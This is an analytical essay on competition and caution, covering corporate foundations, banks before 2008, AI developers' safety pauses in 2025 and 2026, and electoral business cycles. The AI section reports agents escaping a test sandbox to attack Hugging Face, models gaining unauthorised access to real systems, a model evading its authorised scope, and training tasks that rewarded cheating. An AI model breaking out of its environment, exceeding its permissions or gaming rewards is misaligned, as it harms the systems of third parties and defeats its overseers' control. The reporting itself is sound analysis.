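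Denmark has another kind of patient owner, the industrial foundation. This is a charity-like body with no owners of its own that controls a company, usually because the founder donated the shares. Foundations of this kind control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies.

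Some of this may have been true before the foundations took over, because founders are more likely to give away a company that has already succeeded than one that is about to close. Low debt protects a firm in bad years but can slow its expansion in good ones. Similarly, cautious firms in Dutta and Radner's model lasted longer but were worth less to investors.

A company controlled by a foundation can still grow rapidly, as Novo Nordisk did. Sales of its diabetes and obesity drugs made it Europe's most valuable listed company for a time in 2023 and 2024. Its foundation holds most of the votes but only a minority of the shares, so the company can raise money from outside investors without giving them the power to force a sale. But patents protected those drugs from direct copies, and one company's success is weak evidence of how foundation-owned firms do on average.

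These foundations also give money away, often to science. Danish law and their charters limit what they can do, but a foundation that spent all its dividends on research would grow only as fast as the shares it kept. It would grow more slowly than an owner who reinvested the dividends, however far ahead it planned.

### The case against corporate short-termism

Steven Kaplan (2018) argued in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that if investors forced companies to neglect the future, the damage should already have appeared. Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since at least the early 1980s. Companies that sacrificed their long-run profits then should have been doing badly decades later, but corporate profits were close to record levels. Kaplan also pointed out that if listed companies passed up many good long-term projects, venture capital funds that financed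 such projects should have earned enormous returns, and on the whole they hadn't.

Mark Roe added in *Missing the Target* (2022) that research spending has risen and that investors have eagerly bought shares in technology companies whose profits lay far ahead. Amazon, for example, went public in 1997 and didn't make a full-year profit until 2003, but investors continued to pay for its expansion, and those who held their shares did extremely well.

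Ordinary share prices also depend mostly on the distant future. If investors require a return of 8% and expect a company's payouts to grow 5% a year forever, 57% of today's share price comes from payouts more than twenty years away. An investor who cared only about the next twenty years, and couldn't sell the shares to anyone more patient, would pay only 43% of that price.

Investors may still misjudge distant profits, by being too optimistic about fashionable start-ups and too impatient with established manufacturers. High profits could also come from weak competition, in which case they would be little evidence of whether companies invest enough. Kaplan's and Roe's evidence is strongest against the idea that markets systematically remove firms with distant goals. A firm that can persuade investors it will make large profits in 2046 can probably raise the money to survive until then.

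### When the purpose isn't profit

Almost all the firms in these studies, including the long-term ones, aim to make money, and researchers judge them by how much they make. Amazon's investors, for example, were waiting for profits. The twenty-year firm wants to leave its customers better off, whether or not they ever pay for the benefit. Evidence on how such a purpose fares has to come from firms that have adopted one.

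Some companies commit, in their legal charters or through private certification, to serving workers, customers or the environment as well as shareholders. The online marketplace Etsy held one such certification when it listed in 2015. Two years later, investors complained about Etsy's costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut staff and let its certification lapse. The French food company Danone adopted a legal social mission in 2020 with nearly unanimous shareholder support. In 2021, after activist investors complained that its shares lagged behind its rivals', the board removed the chief executive who had championed the mission, but Danone kept its new legal status.

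Investors and boards changed who ran both companies, and Etsy's commitment ended too. No competitor drove either company out of business, so this is more like the pressure on fund managers than the slow loss of market share in the two-firm example. Two famous cases can't show how often this happens, and companies whose investors left them alone didn't make the news.

Non-profit organisations are a better comparison, because they can't distribute profits to owners and often compete directly with firms that do. American hospices, which care for dying people, come closest to the two-firm example. In 2000, about 30% of them were for-profit. By the early 2020s, about 75% were, according to the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress on public health insurance for older people.

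Families can seldom judge a hospice in advance, and they rarely use one often enough to learn from experience. Medicare pays for most hospice care, largely by the day, so a hospice earns more from patients who need little attention and live for a long time. For-profit hospices have such patients more often. They can also raise capital from investors, which makes it easier to open new sites. Much of the shift to for-profits came from new hospices opening rather than non-profits closing. These figures overstate how much care moved to for-profits, because they count organisations rather than patients and non-profit hospices tend to be larger.

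Non-profits, by contrast, still run more than half of American community hospitals, despite decades of competition from for-profit chains. They pay no corporate income tax, can receive donations, and can borrow cheaply through tax-exempt bonds, which together offset part of the cost of their mission. But many also charge high prices and pursue debts much as for-profit hospitals do, so a hospital that is still legally non-profit may not have kept its original purpose.

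## Banks that held back before 2008

In ordinary years, a cautious bank can look like a less successful version of a reckless one. The crash that ended the credit boom of the early 2000s showed the difference between them, so we can see what the banks that held back lost by being cautious, over both good years and bad ones.

In July 2007, the Financial Times asked Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, about the bank's lending for private equity buyouts. He answered that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", though he expected things to get complicated once money became scarce (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Musical chairs theory of markets*, 2007). He resigned in November, on the day Citigroup announced $8 billion to $11 billion in losses (Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent*).

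Prince explained the remark in April 2010 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government had set up to find the causes of the crash. *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown* (Foley, 2010) reports that he compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts. If he had told his bankers to stay out of a market for a year or so until it became more rational, he said, they would have left for other banks, leaving nobody to do business later. He added that he had asked regulators to curb risky lending (*Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities*, The Irish Times, 2010). If so, he wanted a rule that would bind his rivals too, as Clarke's account of collective action would predict. But his bank had needed a public rescue, so he also had good reason to describe himself as trapped.

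Prince told the commission that his remark was about loans for buyouts, not mortgages, and mortgages caused most of the damage at Citigroup. The bank held $43 billion of supposedly very safe mortgage investments, which its board didn't discuss until September 2007, and it had to write off $30 billion of them.

### How small margins became high returns

Bank managers and investors often judged a bank by its *return on equity*, its profit divided by its shareholders' capital. A bank can raise this figure by borrowing more. Suppose two banks each own $100 of assets that earn 5%, and borrow at 4%. The first has $10 of shareholders' capital and $90 of debt, so it makes $1.40, a 14% return on equity. The second has $4 of capital and $96 of debt, so it makes only $1.16, but its return on equity is 29%. If the assets then lose 4% of their value, the first bank loses 40% of its capital and the second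 loses all of it.

Mortgage securities let banks borrow even more against each dollar of capital. Citigroup's $43 billion was in the top layers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage securities and divide the payments into layers. The top layer loses money only after the layers below it are wiped out, so rating agencies gave it their highest grade, AAA. American rules required a bank to hold only about $1.60 of capital for every $100 of such securities.

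Suppose the securities paid 0.3 percentage points more than Citigroup's borrowing cost. That margin would have added almost 19 percentage points to the return on the capital behind them. On $43 billion, it would have come to $129 million a year, so the $30 billion write-off would equal more than 230 years of that income.

Until house prices fell across the country, the accounts showed the income and no loss. An owner who asked for a high return on equity therefore got one, but also took on a risk that return on equity did not measure.

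### Lending standards that depend on rivals

In *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (1994), Raghuram Rajan explained how sensible bank managers could end up making bad loans together. The managers he describes have short horizons and care what the market thinks of them now. A manager can hide a bad loan for a while by lending the borrower more money, which keeps this year's profit up but makes the eventual loss larger.

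Whether a bank manager hides losses depends on what other banks report. Suppose half of all managers are good, and that in a normal year 20% of good managers and 60% of poor ones have serious losses. If one bank admits losses while its rivals report healthy profits, shareholders should lower their estimate of the chance that its manager is good from 50% to 25%. If every bank admits losses, shareholders will blame the economy and hardly change their estimate. Each manager therefore has a reason to keep lending freely until a shock is bad enough for all of them to admit losses together.

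Rajan found support for this theory in the banking crisis in New England in the early 1990s. His model describes an incentive effect, because managers change their behaviour and no bank has to shrink or close. Selection would also occur if shareholders dismissed the first manager to admit his losses.

American mortgage lenders also relaxed their standards, though the role of rivals is less clear. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, found that lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants in areas where demand for credit grew faster, and paid less attention there to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The result held when the economists accounted for rising house prices and for how many mortgages lenders sold on to investors.

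Demand can have this effect even if no lender fears losing customers. In an earlier theory by Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, some applicants come to a bank because another bank has turned them down. When demand is weak, they make up a large share of applicants, so checking everyone carefully is profitable. In a boom, most applicants are new, and the checks catch fewer bad risks.

In a 2008 draft, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues reported that the entry of large new lenders triggered a decline in lending standards. This is closer to Prince's account than the published version, which emphasises demand. The effects of competition and demand are hard to separate, since new lenders probably prefer to enter areas where demand is growing.

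### What happened to fast-growing banks

If risky lending pays at first and costs more later, banks that grow quickly should look good and then do badly. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, tested this on 664 listed American banks between 1972 and 2014. Each year they compared the quarter of banks whose loans had grown fastest over the previous three years with the quarter whose loans had grown slowest.

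| Fast-growing banks compared with slow-growing ones | At the end of the fast growth | Three years later | Average for all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a percentage of assets | 0.21 points higher | 0.16 points lower | 0.77% |
| Money set aside for bad loans, as a percentage of loans | 0.38 points lower | 0.17 points higher | 0.68% |

Over those three years, shares in the fast-growing banks returned about 7 percentage points a year less than those in the slow-growing banks. The pattern also held outside recessions, so bad luck with the economy doesn't explain it. Share analysts were too optimistic about the fast growers, and after three years they still expected the fast growers' earnings to rise faster than the slow growers'.

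Fahlenbrach and colleagues think the banks probably didn't realise how risky their new loans were, because they would otherwise have set aside more money for losses. But they can't rule out that executives knew and hid it, or that loan officers took risks that their superiors couldn't see.

These results suggest that cautious lending usually pays off within about three years, soon enough for a bank with ordinary patience to wait. They also suggest that selection has few stable differences in growth to act on, because fast-growing banks seldom stay that way. Of 596 banks, 481 moved between the four growth groups at least once, and 256 spent time in both the fastest and the slowest. Fahlenbrach and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on lasting differences in banks' business models, owners or incentives.

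Some differences did last, however. *This Time Is the Same* (2011), an earlier paper by the same three economists, compared banks' performance in the crises of 1998 and 2007–2008. Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and Citigroup lost about half its market value in two months. For every percentage point that a bank's shares lost in the 1998 crisis, they lost another 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower was also 5 percentage points more likely to fail in the later crisis, compared with an average chance of failure of 7.5%.

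Banks that did badly in both crises tended to borrow more, rely more on short-term funding and grow faster beforehand. A bank can therefore speed up or slow down its lending while its funding stays fragile. The crisis of 1998 apparently hurt such banks without removing them or changing how they worked. Their poor performance in both crises wasn't due to the same chief executives staying in charge. Another possible explanation is that banks that recovered strongly saw no need to change, but the three economists tested this and found no evidence for it.

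### Four American banks

Averages can't show what happened inside a bank that held back. JPMorgan Chase mostly stayed out of making CDOs, and in late 2006 it sold much of its exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Wells Fargo refused to offer mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debt grew. But Wells Fargo made many other risky home loans, and JPMorgan returned to subprime lending in 2007, which its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, later admitted was too early.

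Washington Mutual, the largest American savings bank, went the other way. In January 2005 its board approved a plan to make more high-risk home loans because they earned more. These are the total assets of these three banks and Citigroup at the end of each year, in billions of dollars:

| | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 1,157 | 1,352 | 2,175 |
| Wells Fargo | 428 | 482 | 1,310 |
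| Citigroup | 1,484 | 1,884 | 1,938 |
| Washington Mutual | 308 | 346 | 0 |
| Share held by JPMorgan and Wells Fargo | 47% | 45% | 64% |

The two more cautious banks' share of the group's assets fell by about 2 percentage points in two years of the boom, then rose by 19 in the two years after it. Most of the gain came from buying other banks. Comparing banks by size also misses some of the risk-taking, since Washington Mutual grew no faster than Wells Fargo but changed the kind of loans it made.

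Wells Fargo lost customers. It estimated that it had given up 2% to 4% of the American mortgage market in 2006, or $60 billion to $120 billion of new loans. JPMorgan earned about 13% on its shareholders' capital that year, compared with 19% at Citigroup. But investors don't seem to have punished JPMorgan. Its share price rose 24% between the end of 2004 and the end of 2006, while Citigroup's rose 16%. JPMorgan was recovering from a weak period and had recently merged with another bank, so caution may have had little to do with the difference.

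Dimon kept his job, but Prince's fear that bankers would leave is harder to check because banks don't publish who left or why. Even if he was right about his securities division, losing its buyout bankers would have hurt that division without threatening the rest of Citigroup. The company also had large consumer businesses in the United States and abroad, and its total revenue was $80 billion to $100 billion a year.

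### Toronto-Dominion and HBOS

Toronto-Dominion, a large Canadian bank, decided in 2005 to leave the business of structured products, which are complex investments that banks build from loans and derivatives. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, said he didn't think a bank should do things its leaders didn't understand. The bank's rival CIBC kept expanding in these products and wrote off more than C$7 billion on them in its 2008 financial year.

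Between October 2005 and October 2007, CIBC's share price rose 41% and TD's rose 28%. A year later, CIBC's was 24% below its 2005 level and TD's was 2% above it. The gap during the boom overstates the cost of caution, because CIBC started from a low price after paying billions to settle claims over the collapse of the energy company Enron.

TD could easily afford to leave the business. It earned most of its money from ordinary branches, and Canada has only a few large banks, which foreign companies can't freely take over. The same protection helped CIBC, which raised C$2.9 billion by selling new shares and stayed independent. Both chief executives kept their jobs until 2014, so competition did little to favour either bank's approach.

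HBOS, a British bank created by a merger in 2001, had more than doubled its assets by 2007. It aimed for a return on equity of 20% and lent heavily to property developers. Its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, warned that it was growing too fast and lost his job soon afterwards. He says he was dismissed because of the warning, which HBOS denied. If he is right, cautious people lost influence inside the bank years before it was clear whether its loans were sound. Dismissals of this kind can select against caution much faster than competition between banks, which takes years to drive out a cautious one.

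By September 2008, HBOS could no longer fund itself. In *‘An accident waiting to happen’* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards put the losses of the bank's corporate lending division at about £25 billion, a fifth of the division's loans.

### Who bought whom

The crash gave the surviving banks a chance to buy their rivals cheaply. Depositors took $16.7 billion out of Washington Mutual in the ten days or so before regulators closed it on 25 September 2008. JPMorgan bought its branches, deposits and loans for $1.9 billion the same day. It had already bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, a larger bank that had acquired a big lender of the kind of mortgages Wells Fargo had refused to make.

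Buying a failed rival was risky too. Lloyds TSB, a more cautious British bank, agreed to buy HBOS after the government promised to set aside competition law, and it took on HBOS's losses. The combined bank needed about £20 billion of public money, the state ended up owning 43% of it, and Lloyds TSB's shareholders lost most of their investment. They would have done better if their bank had stayed out of the rescue. JPMorgan later paid $13 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities, many of which Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold before JPMorgan bought them.

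Governments also kept many expanding banks alive. The US government put $45 billion into Citigroup and, according to CNN, came to own a third of it. Citigroup ended 2008 with more assets than it had in 2006. Its lenders got their money back, so they had little reason to charge fragile banks more in future. Its shareholders did much worse. Prince told the commission that his own shares had fallen from $50 to less than $1.

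The rescue preserved Citigroup but not the wealth of its existing shareholders. Selection among banks mostly stopped, though selection among owners still worked to some extent. A rescue can also preserve a bank's habits, since its staff and business practices may outlast its shareholders.

The cautious banks could expand after the crash partly because government rescues had stopped other banks' losses from spreading to them. Banks lend to each other, so if Citigroup had collapsed, JPMorgan would have lost money on everything Citigroup owed it. JPMorgan itself received $25 billion of public capital, though Dimon said it hadn't needed the money.

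### Did bankers know?

All this counts as evidence about competition only if bankers saw the danger and carried on because rivals did. They may have thought the assets were safe. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. If they had expected a crash, some should have sold their houses or put off buying. The managers were no more cautious than lawyers or analysts of other industries, and some bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones.

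The test can't show what chief executives believed, but other evidence suggests that some of them knew just as little. Citigroup's Charles Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that $40 billion of AAA-rated assets on a $2 trillion balance sheet wouldn't normally have raised a concern. Merrill Lynch's chief executive was "startled" to learn that his firm held $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities, as HousingWire reported. Citigroup did have some of the right safeguards. Prince made its chief risk officer independent of the business units on the day he took over in 2003, according to the commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010).

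Other people saw the danger. The hedge fund firm Paulson & Co. told Congress that in 2005 it had become very concerned about weak lending standards, and that it had made large gains by betting against mortgage debt. Kerry Killinger, Washington Mutual's chief executive, wrote to his chief risk officer in March 2005 that he had never seen such a risky housing market, according to emails a Senate investigation later published. His bank still continued with its plan for high-risk loans.

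Competition therefore seems to explain Citigroup's buyout loans, where Prince appears to have seen the risk and felt unable to stop, but ignorance better explains its mortgage investments. An obedient AI that knew Prince wanted to keep the bank solvent might have warned him about the $43 billion in mortgage investments, if it had understood the securities better than the rating agencies did. It would have been less help with the buyout loans, since he already expected easy credit to end.

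Shareholders may also have wanted the risk. Someone who puts $4 into a bank can't lose more than $4, even if the bank's assets fall by $10, because lenders or taxpayers bear the rest. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, who found signs that institutional investors pushed managers towards risky business models and rewarded them for it. They also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. If this is right, many banks took risks because their owners asked them to, and obedient AI would have taken the same risks more efficiently.

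*Foreseen Risks* proposes another explanation, in which banks lend more riskily in good times, without any bad incentives or biased judgement, because economic conditions change how much their own future is worth. That could explain why all banks loosen their standards together. It fits less well with the finding that investors and analysts repeatedly overestimated individual banks that had grown fast.

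### How long a cautious bank could wait

For a cautious bank to overtake its expanding rivals, the crash has to be severe enough to erase their lead, and the cautious bank has to survive until it happens. To see how severe the crash must be, suppose an expanding bank earns 19% a year on its capital and a cautious one earns 13%, as Citigroup and JPMorgan did in 2006, and both reinvest all their earnings. The expanding bank's capital grows about 5% a year relative to the cautious bank's. After a five-year boom, the expanding bank loses its lead if the crash costs it more than 23% of its capital.

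If the expanding bank loses 80% in the crash, the boom has to last about 31 years for it to come out ahead. If a rescue covers half of that loss, ten years are enough. Rescues can therefore change which bank wins even when the reckless bank's owners still bear some of the loss.

The second requirement depends on how patient customers, staff and shareholders are. If a bank that left a popular market lost a fifth of its specialists every year, it would keep 64% of them after two years and 33% after five. TD left structured products about two years before credit markets froze in August 2007, and JPMorgan cut its subprime exposure less than a year before. Neither had to defend its caution for as long as Tony Dye, the British fund manager who warned about share prices for five years before he lost his job. Both banks survived, which shows that a large, diversified bank can be cautious in part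 of its business for a short time. A specialist mortgage lender that became cautious in 2002 would have found this much harder.

The cautious banks also benefited because bad loans eventually hurt the lender. When a borrower stops paying, the holder of the loan loses money, usually within a few years. A company whose product leaves customers worse off after twenty years may never lose money as a result. Its more careful rival, like the twenty-year firm, could then wait indefinitely for a reversal that doesn't come.

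## AI developers that held back in 2025 and 2026

Developers of advanced AI face a similar choice between caution and growth. They can check their revenue every day, but nobody can measure how much safer the world becomes when they train a model more slowly. In 2026, several developers changed their safety policies, paused training or delayed models, and publicly explained why. Unlike the banks, they haven't been through a crash that shows who was right, so the evidence covers only what they lost by being cautious in the first few months.

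### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures.

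Because of competition, Anthropic left this pledge out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of this passage. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

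OpenAI had reserved a similar option in April 2025, when it updated its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that this might happen if other developers made no similar promises.

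This was an incentive effect. Anthropic changed its policy because of what its rivals might do, not because it had fallen behind them. Its revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025, while the pledge was still in force. But Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, so that growth doesn't show how much keeping the pledge would have hurt its business.

### What the companies paused

Anthropic slowed some of its work before any public incident. In April 2026, it froze changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing them. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks during the freeze. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy,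 and stopped developing most new features.

Most of the other pauses followed break-ins. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the company's response. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again, for 11 days according to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

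| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Training on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August |
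| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for a new model | More than a month |

Anthropic described the last delay in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company used the time to improve its protection against theft.

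Developers also held back models they had already trained. OpenAI delayed Astra, which it judged able to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance, but began to release it in September. Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

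In nearly all these cases, the danger had already shown up in an incident or a test, which made safety much easier to measure than it usually is. Many of the delays also protected the company's own business, since a stolen model can help a competitor and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that developers will give up revenue for a benefit nobody can see.

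Some pauses may also go unannounced. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had probably begun before it made that claim.

### Revenue, rankings and investors

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Revenue is the most direct public measure of what the pauses cost, and Anthropic's prospectus contains more revenue data than any earlier source. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited, but not the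 half-year accounts.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth then slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue.

The summer pauses fell in that quarter, but Mowshowitz has other explanations for the slowdown. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, one model had problems with data retention, and Astra was impressive. OpenAI had also cut its prices fivefold in July.

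OpenAI seems to have gained on Anthropic despite announcing the more drastic pause. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at the current rate, at close to $70 billion. A report in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. Such a rise in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

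Neither company fell behind in model quality. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra joint first on 7 September, and had Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 ahead by the end of the month.

It's too early to see the full cost of the pauses, however. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model should reduce sales quickly. But most of the models that customers were using last summer had probably finished training before the pauses, so any lost sales would appear in later quarters.

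The two companies also paused at around the same time, so neither had much chance to overtake the other. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, might have gained on both. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If open-model developers could keep up their pace without new closed models to learn from, they would catch up during a four-month pause.

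Some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The drop followed an event at which the company disclosed some of its finances, so slower growth is a more likely cause than caution.

None of these figures show that competition selected against careful developers, because the company that lost ground in the third quarter was not the one that had announced the bigger pause.

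### One delay or many

A delay loses a developer more market share when the market grows this quickly. Suppose two developers each have half of a market that grows 45% a quarter, and one falls a month behind and never catches up. Its share drops to about 47% and stays there, much like the one-time loss that Christiano described.

If the careful developer lost another month every year, and the market somehow kept growing that fast, it would have 35% of the market after five years. With the same delays and market growth of 45% a year, it would have 46%.

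This assumes that being ahead doesn't help a developer improve its models faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If being ahead does speed up improvement, even a month's delay could cause a growing loss.

Some safeguards also have ongoing costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If all those costs rose by 20% at a company that spent the same share, it would spend another 11% of its revenue, as much as Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing. But a rival that did no monitoring could put the savings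 into growth.

A careful developer may also have to turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, and stricter enforcement would reduce its revenue. Some of these customers would presumably move to a less strict rival.

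Of the ways developers held back, refusing customers matters most for a world of obedient AI. An agent that did what its developer wanted wouldn't break out of a test, so developers could avoid many of the pauses of 2026. But an agent that obeyed its user would help a criminal as readily as anyone else, so a developer that wanted to prevent this would still have to refuse customers.

### What developers say about slowing down

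In its August post, Anthropic said that it was already putting safety before speed, but that an industry-wide agreement on limits required coordination between government and industry that outsiders could verify. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for more coordination of this kind. Axios reported that all the leading AI companies had signed it.

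In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it won't adopt the other proposals unless the whole industry does. According to ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. But Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

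Amodei and Altman were asking for restrictions that would also bind their competitors, as Citigroup's Charles Prince said he had done before 2008. If they mean it, they would accept slower growth as long as nobody gained on them, so a profitable race can continue even if its leaders don't want it to. But they also have reasons to exaggerate, since a company that is ahead benefits if others have to slow down, and one that wants to keep going can blame its rivals.

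Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. This warning might be more trustworthy than a public letter, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But companies list almost everything that could go wrong in these documents, and the warning includes no estimate of how much slower Anthropic's progress would be.

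### Whether a longer pause would last

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes unusual protection against shareholders. The seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Investors at Etsy and Danone helped force out chief executives over costs or weak returns, but Anthropic's new shareholders couldn't force out its chief executive by themselves.

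They may not need to, because Anthropic has large bills to pay no matter who runs it. Since late 2025, it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. According to Mowshowitz, it has about $131 billion in hand. The company could easily afford to lose a few weeks of growth, but if it stopped releasing new models for two years, it might have trouble paying its suppliers, even if every founder wanted to continue the pause.

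## Elections and rivalry between states

Amodei and Altman asked for limits that would bind their rivals too, and only governments can impose those. But parties compete for votes, and states compete for wealth, territory and military strength. If this competition removes far-sighted governments, or leads them to become short-sighted, the governments that remain may not correct the drift towards short-sightedness that competition causes among firms.

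### A boom before the vote

In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus published the first formal model of how elections shape economic policy. In the model, which he summarised in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989), politicians care only about winning, and voters judge them on past results without trying to predict future ones. A government can lower unemployment now, but this raises inflation now and later. It therefore fights inflation soon after an election and stimulates the economy before the next one.

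Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simple version with two years per term. Suppose people expect inflation to stay where it was last year, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%. Voters would like output to be 2% above normal, and their discontent each year is

discontent = (2 − output above normal, in %)² + 2 × inflation, in %.

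By election day, voters give the first year half as much weight as the second. If inflation starts at 3%, the government does best by cutting it to 2% in the first year, which pushes output 1% below normal. In the election year it lets inflation return to 3%, and output rises to 1% above normal. The pattern repeats in the next term.

If voters gave both years equal weight, the government would skip the recession but still create the boom, and inflation would rise by a percentage point every term. So better memories wouldn't be enough; the government would also have to answer for what happens after the vote.

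All politicians in this model are alike, so incentives cause the cycle. For selection to cause it, some politicians would have to refuse to create a boom and lose office more often as a result.

The best American example of Nordhaus's pattern is Richard Nixon's first term, according to *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States*. His administration held the economy back in its first two years and stimulated it before the 1972 election. But *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* studied three decades of data from 18 rich countries and found that output and unemployment generally didn't follow this pattern. Governments may be unable to time a boom that precisely. They have much better control over taxes and spending, so most later studies have looked for cycles in budgets instead.

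### Short-term policy without short-sighted voters

*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1987) showed that budgets can favour the present before an election even if voters are rational and draw the right conclusions. Voters in his model want a competent leader, one who provides more public services and investment from the same taxes. They see taxes and current services immediately, but see how much the government invested only a year later.

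Suppose every leader collects $100 per voter. A competent leader turns this into $120 worth of public goods and an incompetent one into $100 worth. The best policy for either is to divide the total equally between services and investment, so the competent leader provides $60 of each and the incompetent one $50 of each. But before an election, an incompetent leader could provide $60 of services by cutting investment to $40, and voters couldn't tell the two leaders apart before voting.

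The competent leader therefore has to do something an incompetent one wouldn't copy. If he provides $75 of services, he still has $45 left to invest, while an incompetent leader who matched him would have only $25. Suppose the incompetent leader would rather risk losing office than do that much damage to a country he also has to live in. Then he sticks to the best policy, voters correctly conclude that he is incompetent, and the competent leader has the better chance of re-election. Public investment under the competent leader falls from $60 to $45, even though nobody is short-sighted or fooled.

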